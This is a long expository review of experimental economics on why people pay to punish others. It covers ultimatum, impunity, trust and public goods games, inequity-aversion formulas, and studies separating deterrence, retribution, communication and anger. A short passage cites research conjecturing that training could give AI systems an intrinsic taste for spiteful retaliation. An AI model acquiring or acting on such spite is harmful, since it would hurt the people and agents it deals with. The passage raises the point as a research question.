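# How experiments separate the motives for costly punishment

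## Costly punishment and the motives proposed for it

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another party's. In a simple laboratory example, two strangers have 10 units of money to divide. One, the proposer, offers 2 units and would keep 8. The other, the responder, can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. The responder refuses, which costs the responder 2 units and the proposer 8.

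Anyone who cared only about money would have taken the 2 units, so the responder must have had another motive, but we can't tell which from the refusal alone. The responder may have hoped to teach the proposer to offer more next time, or thought that greed deserves a penalty whether or not anyone learns from it. Perhaps the responder wanted equality, since refusing an 8-2 split leaves both players with nothing. The responder may also have wanted the proposer to know that the offer was an insult, or may simply have been angry. All of these motives lead to the same refusal, and they lead to different behavior only when circumstances change. For example, someone who punishes to teach a lesson should stop once nobody is left to learn it, but someone who wants the greedy to suffer has no reason to stop.

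The definition in the first sentence deliberately leaves out motive. Biologists often start from a narrower one. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, quote a classic definition from animal research that requires the target (the party harmed) to cooperate more afterwards, to the punisher's benefit. This definition would exclude acts that bring no such benefit before anyone had asked why people do them.

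### The games

The opening case is an ultimatum game, which the economist Werner Güth and colleagues brought into the laboratory in a 1982 study. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. However, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers offer 40 to 50% of the sum on average, and that responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance falls as offers shrink and quickly approaches zero for offers below 20%.

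In the dictator game, the second player must accept whatever the first player gives. *The nature of human altruism*, by Fehr and Fischbacher, reports that the average gift is much lower than the average offer in the ultimatum game. Ultimatum proposers apparently expect low offers to be refused and offer more to avoid this. We learn a good deal about proposers from this comparison, but little about why responders refuse.

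In the version of the trust game that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, a truster and a trustee each start with 10 units. The truster sends any part of this to the trustee, who then decides how much to send to the truster. The experimenter doubles every amount sent. If both players keep their 10 units, each ends with 10, and if both send all 10, each ends with 20. A selfish trustee would send nothing, but more than half of trustees send something. Some versions also let the truster fine a trustee who returns too little, which makes the game a test of punishment.

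In a public goods game, the members of a group decide how much to put into a project that pays all of them equally. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each of four players 20 tokens, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. With g for a player's contribution, player i earned

π_i = 20 − g_i + 0.4 × (g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).

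Each player earns 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44, and the others earn 24 each. Fehr and Gächter added a punishment stage, in which players saw one another's contributions and could assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point cut the target's earnings from the first stage by 10%, and the punisher paid between 1 token for one point and 30 tokens for ten. With this stage, players contributed an average of between 50 and 95% of their tokens. Without it, more than half of the players contributed nothing in the final period.

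In third-party punishment, the punisher is someone the offence did not affect. Fehr and Fischbacher describe a game in which an allocator holds 100 units, a recipient holds none and a third party holds 50. The allocator can give the recipient any amount. The third party learns the amount and may pay to punish the allocator, who loses three units for every unit the third party spends, which experimenters call a fee-fine ratio of 1:3. When allocators gave less than 50 units, 55% of third parties punished them, and lower gifts led to larger fines. Fehr and Fischbacher read this as the enforcement of a fairness norm. Envy could also explain it, since an allocator who gives away 20 units still has 80, while the third party has 50.

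Many experiments with these games use the strategy method, in which players state their response to every possible move before they learn which move the other player made. A responder might mark "accept" or "reject" for each offer from 0 to 10, and the real offer then determines which answer counts. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace the idea to the economist Reinhard Selten in 1967. They give the example of an experiment with 66 pairs in which only five first movers made the choice that handed the decision to the responder. Waiting for real moves would have produced five observations of responders' decisions, while the strategy method produced 66. The method is especially useful for studying punishment because insulting offers are rare.

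Under the strategy method, people react less strongly to a hypothetical insult than they would to a real one. Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of this method with direct response. Sixteen found no difference, four found a clear one and nine gave mixed evidence, but punishment seemed to be substantially lower under the strategy method. In their own experiment, 28% of players using the strategy method punished a partner who had sent a deceptive message and then acted unfavourably, compared with 56% of players who responded to the actual move. When the partner had honestly announced the unfavourable act, the rates were 12% and 27%. Punishment was roughly twice as common under direct response, but deception increased it under both methods. The survey also found no case in which a treatment effect appeared under the strategy method but not under direct response. A difference between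 conditions found with the strategy method is therefore fairly safe to believe, although the punishment rates themselves are probably too low. A finding of no difference deserves more caution, because weaker reactions may hide a real difference.

### The motives

Deterrence is punishing to change what the target or others do later. A responder who expects ten more rounds with the same proposer might refuse 2 units now to get 4 in a later round. Raihani and Bshary call this special deterrence. They call it general deterrence when the punishment is meant to influence other people, as when a shopkeeper spends more on prosecuting a thief than the goods were worth so that the neighbourhood hears of it. Ruling out further meetings with the target removes only special deterrence if future partners can still find out about the punishment. In a ten-round ultimatum experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher,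 proposers who had just met a refusal raised their next offer, to a different responder, by 7% of the sum, but this does not show that the responders refused in order to raise later offers.

Retribution is punishing someone because they deserve harm for doing wrong, regardless of the consequences. For example, a player acts from retribution if they fine a cheat because the cheat deserves it, even after the last round of the last game, when no one can learn from the fine. The most familiar form of retribution is revenge for an injury to oneself.

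Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, can motivate punishment even when no one has done anything wrong. If a lottery gives one player 2 units and another 8, the poorer player may pay to shrink the gap. People usually dislike inequality more when they have less than the other party than when they have more.

Someone with a communicative motive wants the target to know that they were punished and why, as an end in itself. For example, a former tenant may spend more on a lawsuit than the deposit was worth, mainly so that the landlord has to hear what he did wrong. The tenant would be content if the landlord listened but never changed. Special deterrence also requires the target to know about the punishment, but only as a means to better behaviour.

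Private expression is acting out anger or refusing unfair treatment even when nobody else will know. An employee who receives a small gift card for a month of unpaid overtime might cut it up at home and tell no one, even though the employer has already paid for the card and loses nothing. A low offer can sting in the same way because, as *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* points out, a proposer would make it only if they thought the responder likely to accept. To distinguish private expression from the communicative motive, *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* contrasts an account in which people punish to tell the partner of their discontent with a catharsis account, in which letting the feeling out should bring relief without any audience.

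Spite is a desire to harm or outdo others regardless of what they did. A spiteful player would fine a generous partner as readily as a stingy one if the fine hurt the partner enough or put the player ahead. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite more broadly, as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences under at least some conditions. Their definition includes vengefulness, which counts as retribution in the narrower usage.

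### Motive and function

Why a person punishes on a given occasion is a separate question from why people have that motive at all. Fehr and Gächter recall the fuel shortage of 1979, when American drivers waited in long queues for petrol and got into fistfights with those who pushed in; one queue-jumper was shot dead. The attackers could hardly expect to meet the same people again, so anger is a likelier motive than future benefit. But fewer drivers push in when they know that others get angry like this, and a disposition to anger may have spread among our ancestors because it deterred such behaviour. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, describe this as a commitment hypothesis, in which a person who will predictably lash out, even at a loss, gets fairer treatment.

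There are rival evolutionary accounts. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) contrast theories in which punishment evolved to maintain cooperative group norms with theories in which it evolved to increase the individual's own gains from cooperation. Raihani and Bshary add a competitive function. When people compete mainly with those around them, punishing a rival can benefit the punisher if the rival loses more than the punisher does, even if the rival never behaves any better.

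Writers on punishment often confuse its motive with its function. If people punish in an anonymous game that they know to be over, and they understand the rules, then deterrence is not their motive there, though it may be the function of the motive they do have. Some evolutionary psychologists argue that human feelings evolved among people who usually met again, and that these feelings lead people to punish in laboratory games even when they will not. An experiment on motives cannot settle whether this theory is right, but even if it is, a player who punishes out of anger is not doing so to deter anyone.

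For AI systems, training takes the place of evolution, and Macé and colleagues suggest several ways it might produce a taste for punishing. A model trained to imitate people who retaliate when they gain nothing by it may learn to value retaliation for its own sake. Training among other agents may favour harsh punishers because the others yield to them. A simple preference for hurting defectors may also be easier to learn than a calculation of when punishment is beneficial. That work does not yet test these conjectures experimentally.

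Two further terms describe an agent's current behaviour, regardless of how that behaviour arose. An agent retaliates strategically if it does so because it expects to affect later behaviour, and stops when no such effect is possible. It retaliates intrinsically if it continues even when it understands that retaliation can have no later effect. In *Intrinsic and instrumental reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) similarly distinguished generous players who repay past kindness from those who are kind in order to receive kindness later. They found that the sacrifices in their repeated game mostly fitted the second motive.

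Punishment in a one-shot game, which is played once with a given partner and with no later encounter, counts as intrinsic retaliation only if the player understands that the game is one-shot. A player who wrongly suspects another round may be retaliating strategically. Retribution, inequity aversion and private expression can all motivate intrinsic retaliation. The communicative motive can too, but only if the target finds out about the punishment. Hiding the punishment from the target may therefore stop a punisher who never cared about later behaviour.

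### Why the standard designs confound the motives

In the earlier example from Fehr and Gächter's game, one player contributed nothing and earned 44 tokens, while the three contributors earned 24 each, 8 fewer than under full cooperation. Suppose one contributor spends 2 tokens on two punishment points. The free rider loses 20% of 44 tokens, or 8.8, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 tokens to 13.2. The free rider sees the total deduction on the screen and, if there is another period, has a reason to contribute. By spending those 2 tokens, the contributor has hurt a free rider, reduced an inequality, expressed disapproval and perhaps relieved some anger.

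Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, identify the central difficulty in separating the motives, which is that a cheat's victim both suffers a loss and ends up poorer than the cheat. Studies that link players' anger to the fines they impose do not resolve this, because the anger could come from the loss or from being poorer than the cheat.

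*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) explains that the usual price of punishment makes these motives harder to separate. At a fee-fine ratio of 1:3, a punisher gains two units relative to the target for every unit spent, so anyone who wants to catch up or get ahead has a reason to use an option that the experimenter meant for disciplining cheats. At 1:1, the gap between them would stay the same. Refusing an offer of 2 units out of 10 suits someone who wants equal payoffs even better, because the ratio is 1:4 and the gap falls from 6 units to zero.

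Percentage fines introduce a different distortion, which Raihani and Bshary also note. The two points that take 8.8 tokens from the defector would take only 4.8 from a fellow contributor. Players who want to destroy as much of other people's money as possible will therefore punish defectors, and their choices will look like moral judgement.

Claessens and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that people are often unaware of what their punishing is for, so asking players why they punished may not reveal their motives. Experimenters have mostly changed the games instead, varying one feature at a time. For example, a thief can start with so little that he still has less than his victim after stealing. The victim then suffers a loss without ending up worse off than the thief. Claessens and colleagues built a set of six games on this principle. Other designs keep the payoffs the same and change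 what the target learns or whether the two players will meet again.

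## Writing down what each motive predicts

An experiment on why people punish begins on paper. The experimenter works out what a person with each motive would do in a proposed game, and changes the game if they would all do the same thing. It helps to write the gain from punishing as a sum:

gain = −c + D + E + R + M + X

Here c is the fee. Deterrence works through D, the value of any change in later behaviour. Inequity aversion works through E, the value of the change in inequality, which is negative if punishing makes the inequality worse. Retribution works through R, the value of harming someone who did wrong on purpose. The communicative motive works through M, the value of being understood by the target, and private expression works through X, the value of refusing itself, whether or not anyone learns of it. A player punishes when the sum is above zero. For someone who cares only about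 money and expects no later effect, the sum is −c.

### Removing one term at a time

Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, describe a trust game in which de Quervain and colleagues varied the cost of punishment. An investor whose partner had abused their trust could assign up to 20 punishment points. In one condition, each point cost the investor 1 unit and the partner 2. In another, it cost the investor nothing and the partner 2. In a third, the points were symbolic and cost neither player anything. Almost all investors punished as hard as they could when it was free, and most still punished, but less, when they had to pay. Brain scans showed more activity in a region that responds to rewards when free points took money than when points were symbolic, and the researchers concluded that punishing a cheat is satisfying. But taking money from a cheat who is ahead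 also narrows the gap between the players. Both R and E change between the free and symbolic conditions, so either could be the source of the satisfaction.

An announced last round removes D, as does anonymous play with a partner one will never meet again. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, write that one-shot anonymous games rule out hopes of future gain with certainty. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, are more cautious. They write that people who learn that a stranger punished them in the laboratory may behave better in similar situations outside it, and that a punisher could be hoping for this. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* also questions the habit of reading one-shot punishment as retribution. Hiding the punishment from the target rules out the hope of changing their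 later behavior, but it also removes M.

Experimenters can use the fact that D usually shrinks before it disappears. In *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002) had responders play eight rounds of an ultimatum game, each with a new proposer. In one treatment proposers saw at once whether the responder had rejected their offer, and in the other they learned only their total earnings at the end. Abbink and colleagues predicted that the difference between the treatments would shrink to nothing by the last round if responders rejected low offers to teach proposers to treat the other responders better, because fewer encounters remain after each round. They predicted that the difference would stay constant if responders simply enjoyed punishing openly, because that motive gives them as much reason to reject in round eight as in round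 one.

A 1:1 fee-fine ratio sets E to zero. If the offender starts so poor that they still have less than the punisher after the offence, E is zero or negative, since a fine larger than the fee widens the gap.

The experimenter can remove R by letting a computer choose the offence, because the desire to hurt those who hurt you gives no reason to harm someone who merely benefited from a random draw. Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* presents an early formal model of this desire. The target must still be a real person with real earnings. If responders think nobody is on the other side, they have no inequality to reduce, so E disappears too. An impunity game also removes R, because the rejection takes nothing from the proposer.

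Hiding the punishment removes M, the motive to send the target a message. A free message that reaches the target whether or not the sender punishes also removes it, because the sender can then be understood without paying the fee.

X is the hardest term to remove, because anyone who can punish can also refuse. If a computer makes the offer, there is no unfair treatment to refuse, but this removes R and M as well. Isolating X is easier. In a private impunity game, a responder who rejects the offer gives up their share, while the proposer keeps theirs and never learns of the rejection, so only X can make up for the cost.

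### Inequity aversion in numbers

E has a widely used formula, which comes from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* by Fehr and Schmidt (1999). For two players with payoffs x_i and x_j, the utility of player i is

U_i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0).

In words, this is the player's own payoff, minus α times how far they are behind the other player, minus β times how far they are ahead. Only one penalty can apply at a time. With α = 0.5, being 6 units behind is as bad as losing 3 units. With β = 0.5, a player who is ahead doesn't mind whether they keep a unit or give it to the other player, and with β = 1 they would be willing to throw a unit away to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible and assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1. They also assumed that α is at least as large as β, and set no upper limit on α.

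If a proposer keeps 8 units and offers the responder 2, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to the responder in every version of the game, but the value of rejecting depends on the version.

| Version | Payoffs after rejection (proposer, responder) | Utility of rejecting | Gain over accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 0, 0 | 0 | 6α − 2 |
| Impunity game | 8, 0 | −8α | −2 − 2α |
| Rejection takes 2 from each (1:1) | 6, 0 | −6α | −2 |

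In the ultimatum game, the responder rejects if α exceeds 1/3. In the impunity game, rejecting is always worse than accepting, and it gets worse the more the responder dislikes inequality, because it widens the gap from 6 units to 8. At 1:1, the responder spends 2 units and the gap stays at 6, whatever α is.

The same reasoning predicts when a player will pay to fine someone. A player who is behind and pays 1 unit to take f units from the other player narrows the gap by f − 1. This is worth α(f − 1) to the player, who therefore pays only if f is greater than (1 + α)/α. A fine of 3 units requires an α above 1/2. A fine of 4 units requires an α above 1/3, as does rejecting the 8:2 offer, which takes 4 units from the proposer for each unit the responder gives up. A fine of 1 unit leaves the gap unchanged, so no α is large enough to justify it.

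Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 published estimates of the two parameters and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. A player with the average α would reject the 8:2 offer but would not buy fines at 1:3. The estimates varied widely, though, and about 40% of those for α were zero or negative. Contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, α was larger than β in only about 40% of cases where studies estimated both.

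An α inferred from ultimatum rejections is not proof that inequality caused them. Fehr and Schmidt chose their values to fit such rejections: 30% of people with α = 0, 30% with 0.5, 30% with 1 and 10% with 4. With these values, 70% of responders reject the 8:2 offer. But some of the real responders may have been angry rather than averse to inequality, and a formula without a term for anger includes their anger in α. Nunnari and Pozzi found higher estimates of α in strategic games than in individual choices, as one would expect if α includes anger. It is safer to estimate α from choices between fixed payoffs, where nobody has wronged anybody, and then use that value to predict punishment.

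The predictions also depend on how people measure inequality. In a rival model by Bolton and Ockenfels, players care about their share of the total rather than the difference in payoffs. If a rejection leaves each player with a tenth of what the proposer offered, 8 and 2 become 0.8 and 0.2. The responder's share is one fifth either way, so in that model they never reject. In Fehr and Schmidt's model the gap falls from 6 to 0.6, and the responder again rejects if α exceeds 1/3. Both models predict that the responder accepts in the 1:1 version of the 8:2 offer, where a rejection leaves the gap unchanged and reduces the responder's share to zero.

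### The predictions side by side

The table below shows what each motive predicts on its own, assuming it is strong enough to make the punisher pay the fee. In the ordinary game, the target has chosen an action that leaves the punisher worse off than the target, learns of the punishment, loses more than the punisher pays and will meet the punisher again. Each later row changes only the feature it names, except that private impunity also keeps the rejection secret. An asterisk marks a "yes" or "less" that another motive in the same row also predicts, so we can't use that result to distinguish the two.

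| Condition | Deterrence | Retribution | Inequity aversion | Communicative motive | Private expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Impunity game | No | No | No | Yes* | Yes* |
| Private impunity game | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden punishment | No | Yes* | Yes* | No | Yes* |
| Announced last round | No | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Offence chosen by a computer | No | No | Yes | No | No |
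| 1:1 fee-fine ratio | Yes* | Yes* | No | Yes* | Yes* |
| Free message available | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Less* | Less* |

Only two cells contain a "yes" without an asterisk. Refusals in a private impunity game point to private expression, and punishment after a computer's choice points to inequity aversion. The second inference holds only if the players aren't spiteful, since a spiteful player would punish there too. For this reason, Crockett and colleagues put spite and inequality aversion in one row of the smaller table they drew up for their experiment. A 1:1 ratio can separate the two motives, but only if the spiteful player wants to do harm and not just to get ahead.

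Isolating retribution takes more than one condition. Hiding the punishment while setting the ratio to 1:1 removes deterrence, inequity aversion and the communicative motive, which leaves retribution and private expression. The experimenter then needs a private impunity game to find out how much of the remaining punishment private expression could explain.

A few of the cells are debatable. Rejecting an offer in an impunity game doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff, but it might shame them into offering more next time, so deterrence might predict some rejections. People can be angry about bad luck, so private expression might lead to some punishment after a computer's choice. A free message should reduce punishment by people who want to be heard, but it may also reduce punishment by those who only want to vent their anger. Someone who thinks accepting a bad offer is demeaning may keep refusing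 it no matter how many messages they can send.

A motive's predictions depend as much on how it is defined as on the experiment's conditions. Claessens and colleagues listed what nine strategies predict in their six games, each with one decision about a target who steals and one about a target who doesn't, for twelve decisions in all. Under their deterrent strategy, players punish human thieves even in one-shot games, where deterrence as defined in the table above predicts no punishment. Under their revenge strategy, players punish someone who gained from a theft that the computer chose, whereas retribution in the table requires a culprit. The two strategies differ in only one of the twelve decisions, so a single mistake could put a player in the wrong category. To allow for mistakes, Claessens and colleagues estimated how common each strategy was using a model in which players punish with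 95% probability when their strategy calls for it and 5% when it doesn't.

### When subtraction misleads

No game isolates deterrence, retribution or the communicative motive, so experimenters usually measure them by subtraction. Punishment in the ordinary game minus punishment in an announced last round gives an estimate of deterrence, and refusals in the impunity game minus refusals in the private version give an estimate of the communicative motive. Economists use the same method to study kindness. Fehr and Schmidt's survey describes a trust game by Cox in which players returned about a third more than players gave in a dictator game with the same starting payoffs, which were set by the experimenter instead of a trusting partner. The difference measures reciprocity.

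Subtracting one condition's rejection rate from another's isolates a motive only if the two conditions differ in a single term. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that 56% of responders rejected the 8:2 offer in an ordinary ultimatum game, and 19% did so when a rejection took 2 units from each player. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that about a third of the rejections fit a pure taste for punishment. But the true share may well be higher, because rejecting cost the responder 2 units in both games and took 8 units from the proposer in the first but only 2 in the second. Each unit of harm therefore cost four times as much in the second game. Every 1:1 design, where punishment takes the same amount from both players, has this problem to some degree, because either the harm falls or the fee rises. Letting the offender start poorer avoids it, since the fee and the fine can stay the same.

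Subtraction also assumes that the motives add up, so that removing one leaves the others unchanged. Nunnari and Pozzi describe models that make this assumption, with separate terms for inequality and reciprocity, but also one by Bellemare and colleagues in which the other player's intentions change the weight on inequality. Suppose that a responder has an α of 0.2 towards someone who was merely lucky and 0.5 towards someone who was greedy. They reject a deliberate 8:2 offer, because accepting it is worth 2 − 3 = −1. They accept the same offer from a computer, which is worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and they also accept a deliberate offer at 1:1, where rejecting can't narrow the gap. An experimenter who subtracts the computer condition will attribute the whole rejection to retribution, while one who subtracts the 1:1 condition will attribute all of it to inequity aversion. Both will be wrong, because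 the responder rejects only if the offer is deliberate and rejecting can narrow the gap.

Yes-or-no choices can produce the same error even when the motives do add up. If retribution and inequity aversion are each worth 1.5 units to a responder and rejecting costs 2, the responder will reject when both motives are present and accept when either is missing. It is therefore better to measure the highest fee each player would pay to reject, and to test all four combinations of conditions instead of changing one condition at a time. The responder in this example would pay up to 3 units with both motives present, 1.5 with either one alone and nothing with neither, so removing retribution lowers the highest fee by 1.5 whether or not rejection can close the gap. For the responder whose α depends on intentions, replacing the greedy proposer with a computer lowers the value of closing the 6-unit gap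 from 3 units to 1.2, but makes no difference when rejection can't close the gap. This difference shows that the motives interact, and an experimenter can detect it only by comparing all four combinations.

Interactions are likely in these games. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Rand, 2026) reports an experiment that varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions. Depending on the combination, the option to punish raised players' welfare by as much as 43% or lowered it by as much as 44%. These figures describe punishment's effects, not its motives, but they are a reason to doubt that a motive measured in one version of a game will be as strong in another.

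## Removing the effect on the target in impunity games

The impunity game and its private version are most informative when compared with an ordinary ultimatum game that uses the same sum, offers and wording. A responder who refuses an offer of 2 units out of 10 then gives up 2 units in all three games, and only the effect on the proposer differs.

If responders refuse less often in the impunity game than in the ordinary game, some of them refuse only when it costs the proposer money. They may want to punish, to level the payoffs or to teach a lesson, but we can't tell which from this comparison. A further drop in the private version points to the communicative motive. The remaining refusals can include mistakes and attempts to impress the experimenter as well as private expression.

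The private version undercounts people who want to refuse for its own sake, because refusing also widens the gap between the players. For a responder with the average α of 0.467, refusing is worth about 2.9 units less than accepting. If this person values refusing an insult at 2.5 units, they will accept, but they would have refused if inequality didn't bother them.

### The first impunity games

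Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick published the first well-known impunity experiment in 1995. They wanted to know whether behavior in the ultimatum game is due to responders punishing unfairness or to an experimenter watching. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the design. Proposers had $4 to divide and chose between an equal split and one unequal split, which varied from $2.20 and $1.80 to $3.80 and $0.20. Ten proposers and ten responders played ten rounds, with a new partner each time. One group played an ultimatum game in which the experimenter could see their choices, another played it with their choices hidden from the experimenter, and a third played an impunity game that the experimenter could observe.

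Over the last five rounds of Bolton and Zwick's experiment, the proposer chose the unequal split and the responder accepted it in 30% of the observed ultimatum games, 46% of the unobserved ones and 100% of the impunity games. No responder refused in those 50 impunity games, even though some got 20 cents while the proposer took $3.80. Apparently responders refuse in order to hurt unfair proposers, and accept when refusing wouldn't hurt the proposer. But by then every proposer in the impunity game was choosing the unequal split, so responders had probably come to expect it.

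Güth and Huck (1997), in *From Ultimatum Bargaining to Dictatorship*, followed this up with four games in which the responder could veto both players' payoffs, only the proposer's, only their own, or neither. Proposers were most generous when the responder could veto only the proposer's payoff, and least generous in the impunity game, where responders could veto only their own. The lowest offers that responders would accept tended to follow a similar pattern, but many responders oddly refused some offers while accepting lower ones. Only the proposer knew whether the sum was large or small, so responders had to guess how unfair an offer was.

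Researchers on both sides of the later dispute cite this experiment. Buskens and colleagues cite it as evidence that responders in impunity games hardly ever refuse, while *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* (Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2009) cites it to show that they sometimes do.

### Private refusals and two accounts of them

Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, compared the ultimatum, impunity and private impunity games in three studies. The first used the strategy method. In the second, each responder received a single unfair offer. In the third, responders played a series of one-shot games with a fixed number of unfair offers. Between 60 and 70% of responders refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and 30 to 40% did so in the impunity game. The rate was similar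 in the private impunity game, so it seemed to matter little whether the proposer would find out about the refusal.

Yamagishi and colleagues explain the private refusals with the commitment hypothesis, which holds that predictable anger earns people fairer treatment. The economist Robert Frank had developed this idea of emotion as a commitment device in 1988. A calculating responder can't credibly threaten to refuse a bad offer, because accepting it would leave them better off. Anger makes the threat credible because angry people refuse without weighing what they will lose. But this works only if people can't suppress their anger whenever refusing is useless, so they will sometimes refuse in a private game too, where it does them no good.

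In Yamagishi's studies, responders refused about half as often in the impunity game as in the ultimatum game, so many of them must have cared about what their refusal did to the proposer. If anger made people ignore consequences entirely, they would have refused equally often in both games.

The rival account is that people reject unequal offers to protect their self-respect. In *Respondent's rejection of unequal offer as protection one's identity in ultimatum bargaining*, Fukuno and Ohbuchi (2001) used written scenarios and a laboratory experiment to test the idea that people respond to offers in ways that protect their identity. On this view, someone who accepts 2 units out of 10 agrees to be treated as the lesser party. Refusing avoids this even if nobody finds out, and a responder could refuse calmly.

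The two accounts overlap, since Yamagishi and colleagues also write that anger helps people preserve their integrity, but they differ in what should reduce private refusals. Angry responders should refuse less often after time to cool off, while responders who are protecting their identity should refuse less often if taking the money doesn't feel like agreeing to anything.

Takagishi and colleagues looked for signs of emotion by scanning the brains of 15 students as each responded to ten offers in an impunity game. The researchers had programmed the offers in advance, five equal and five unfair. The students refused about 45% of the unfair offers. When they refused, the scans showed activity in the right anterior insula, a region other studies have linked to anger, disgust and pain. Students with more activity there refused more often. Takagishi and colleagues concluded that the refusals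 were emotional. But the sample was small, and someone who felt their dignity was under attack might well show the same activity.

Evidence for the identity account comes from *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), which Yamagishi also co-wrote. If people refuse unfair offers because they care about fairness in general, they should also be more generous and cooperative in other games. The researchers found no correlation between people's refusals in ultimatum games and their choices in dictator games, trust games and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Participants' answers to questions afterwards suggested that they refused unfair offers to avoid having an inferior status imposed on them. However, a refusal in these ordinary ultimatum games also hurts the proposer, and people's explanations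 of their own behavior aren't always reliable.

### Was the private game private?

Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, doubted that Yamagishi's responders felt unobserved. Some of them had handed their decision in a sealed envelope to an experimenter, who later returned it, possibly with money inside. Others had entered their choices on a computer. They may well have thought that the experimenter knew what they had done.

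Ma and colleagues had 427 students in Hefei, China, play one impunity game each. Every student drew an envelope of cash from a box and went into a cubicle. There they took the money they had been offered or left it in the envelope, and then dropped the sealed envelope into a ballot box. In some sessions, an experimenter stood by in the cubicle and watched. The instructions told some students that the proposer would learn of their decision, and others that the proposer would not. In fact there were no proposers, and the researchers had chosen the offers themselves. Most students received an offer of 2 yuan out of 10, and this is how many of them refused it:

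| | Proposer would learn of the refusal | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Nobody watching | 52.6% | 31.3% |

Almost a third of the students refused the money even though, as far as they could tell, nobody would know. More than half refused if either the proposer or the experimenter would know. The 21-point gap in the bottom row could reflect a wish to tell the proposer off or to look proud. When an experimenter was watching, whether the proposer would also find out made no difference to the refusal rate.

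This could explain why Yamagishi and colleagues found similar refusal rates in their two impunity games. But if their responders had felt watched, we might expect them to refuse as often as the watched students in Hefei. They refused 30 to 40% of the time, much closer to the rate among the unwatched students.

### Refusals when proposers don't know the game

Buskens and colleagues had a different worry about the earlier comparisons. Proposers who know that a refusal can't hurt them make more unfair offers, and responders come to expect such offers. An experimenter can avoid this by programming the offers, but then responders may doubt that the proposers are real.

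They solved this by using real proposers who didn't know which game they were playing. They recruited 156 students at Utrecht University, half as proposers and half as responders. Each student played 48 games with changing, anonymous partners, in alternating blocks of 12 ultimatum games and 12 impunity games, and only the responders knew which game was which. The proposer could offer a 50:50 or an 80:20 split, and faced a 50% chance that a refusal would leave them with nothing from that game. Proposers learned only their total earnings, after the last game, so the impunity game was private.

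Proposers made the unfair offer a little over 40% of the time. Responders refused it in 33.3% of cases in the ultimatum game and in 6.5% of cases in the impunity game. A small part of this difference might come from the communicative motive because, as Buskens and colleagues acknowledge, a refusal in the ultimatum game lowered the proposer's final earnings and so could still send a faint signal.

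The responders nevertheless reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, perhaps because they were frustrated at being unable to punish. Some wore electrodes that measured frowning and brain activity. Prosocial responders, who had shown concern for others' payoffs in a separate test, frowned more at unfair offers, especially in the impunity game. But frowning didn't predict refusals in the ultimatum game, and prosocial responders whose resting brain activity suggested a tendency to anger weren't more likely to refuse either. Buskens and colleagues concluded that people refuse because of their preferences about payoffs, and that anger accompanies refusals but doesn't cause them.

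The ratings of anger are weak evidence for this. Responders gave them only after all 48 games, and even in the impunity game the average was 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately" angry, so the ratings don't show what people would do if they were furious. Angry people may also want to hurt the proposer. Such a person refuses the offer in the ultimatum game, but in the impunity game refusing wouldn't hurt the proposer, so they take the money and stay angry, as the responders in Utrecht seem to have done. The results are hard to reconcile with anger that ignores consequences, but they fit anger that makes people want to hurt the proposer.

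Buskens and colleagues also found that prosocial responders refused 46% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 27% for individualistic responders. This conflicts with the lack of correlation in Yamagishi's 2012 work. *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) cites two more studies in which people's demands in the ultimatum game were only weakly related to how prosocial they were in other games. The link Buskens and colleagues found may therefore depend on how researchers measure prosociality.

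### Why the refusal rates differ

Two further experiments help narrow down the possible reasons for the conflict. In *Influence in the Face of Impunity*, Kritikos and Tan (2016) had proposers at a German university put real cash into envelopes. When proposers learned of the responder's decision, six of the seven responders who were offered up to 10% refused, and everyone who was offered more accepted. When proposers didn't learn of it, 22 of the 50 gave nothing at all and only two gave something below 10%, which one of the two responders refused. Responders had so few small offers to refuse that there is good reason to restrict proposers to a fair and an unfair offer, as Buskens and colleagues did.

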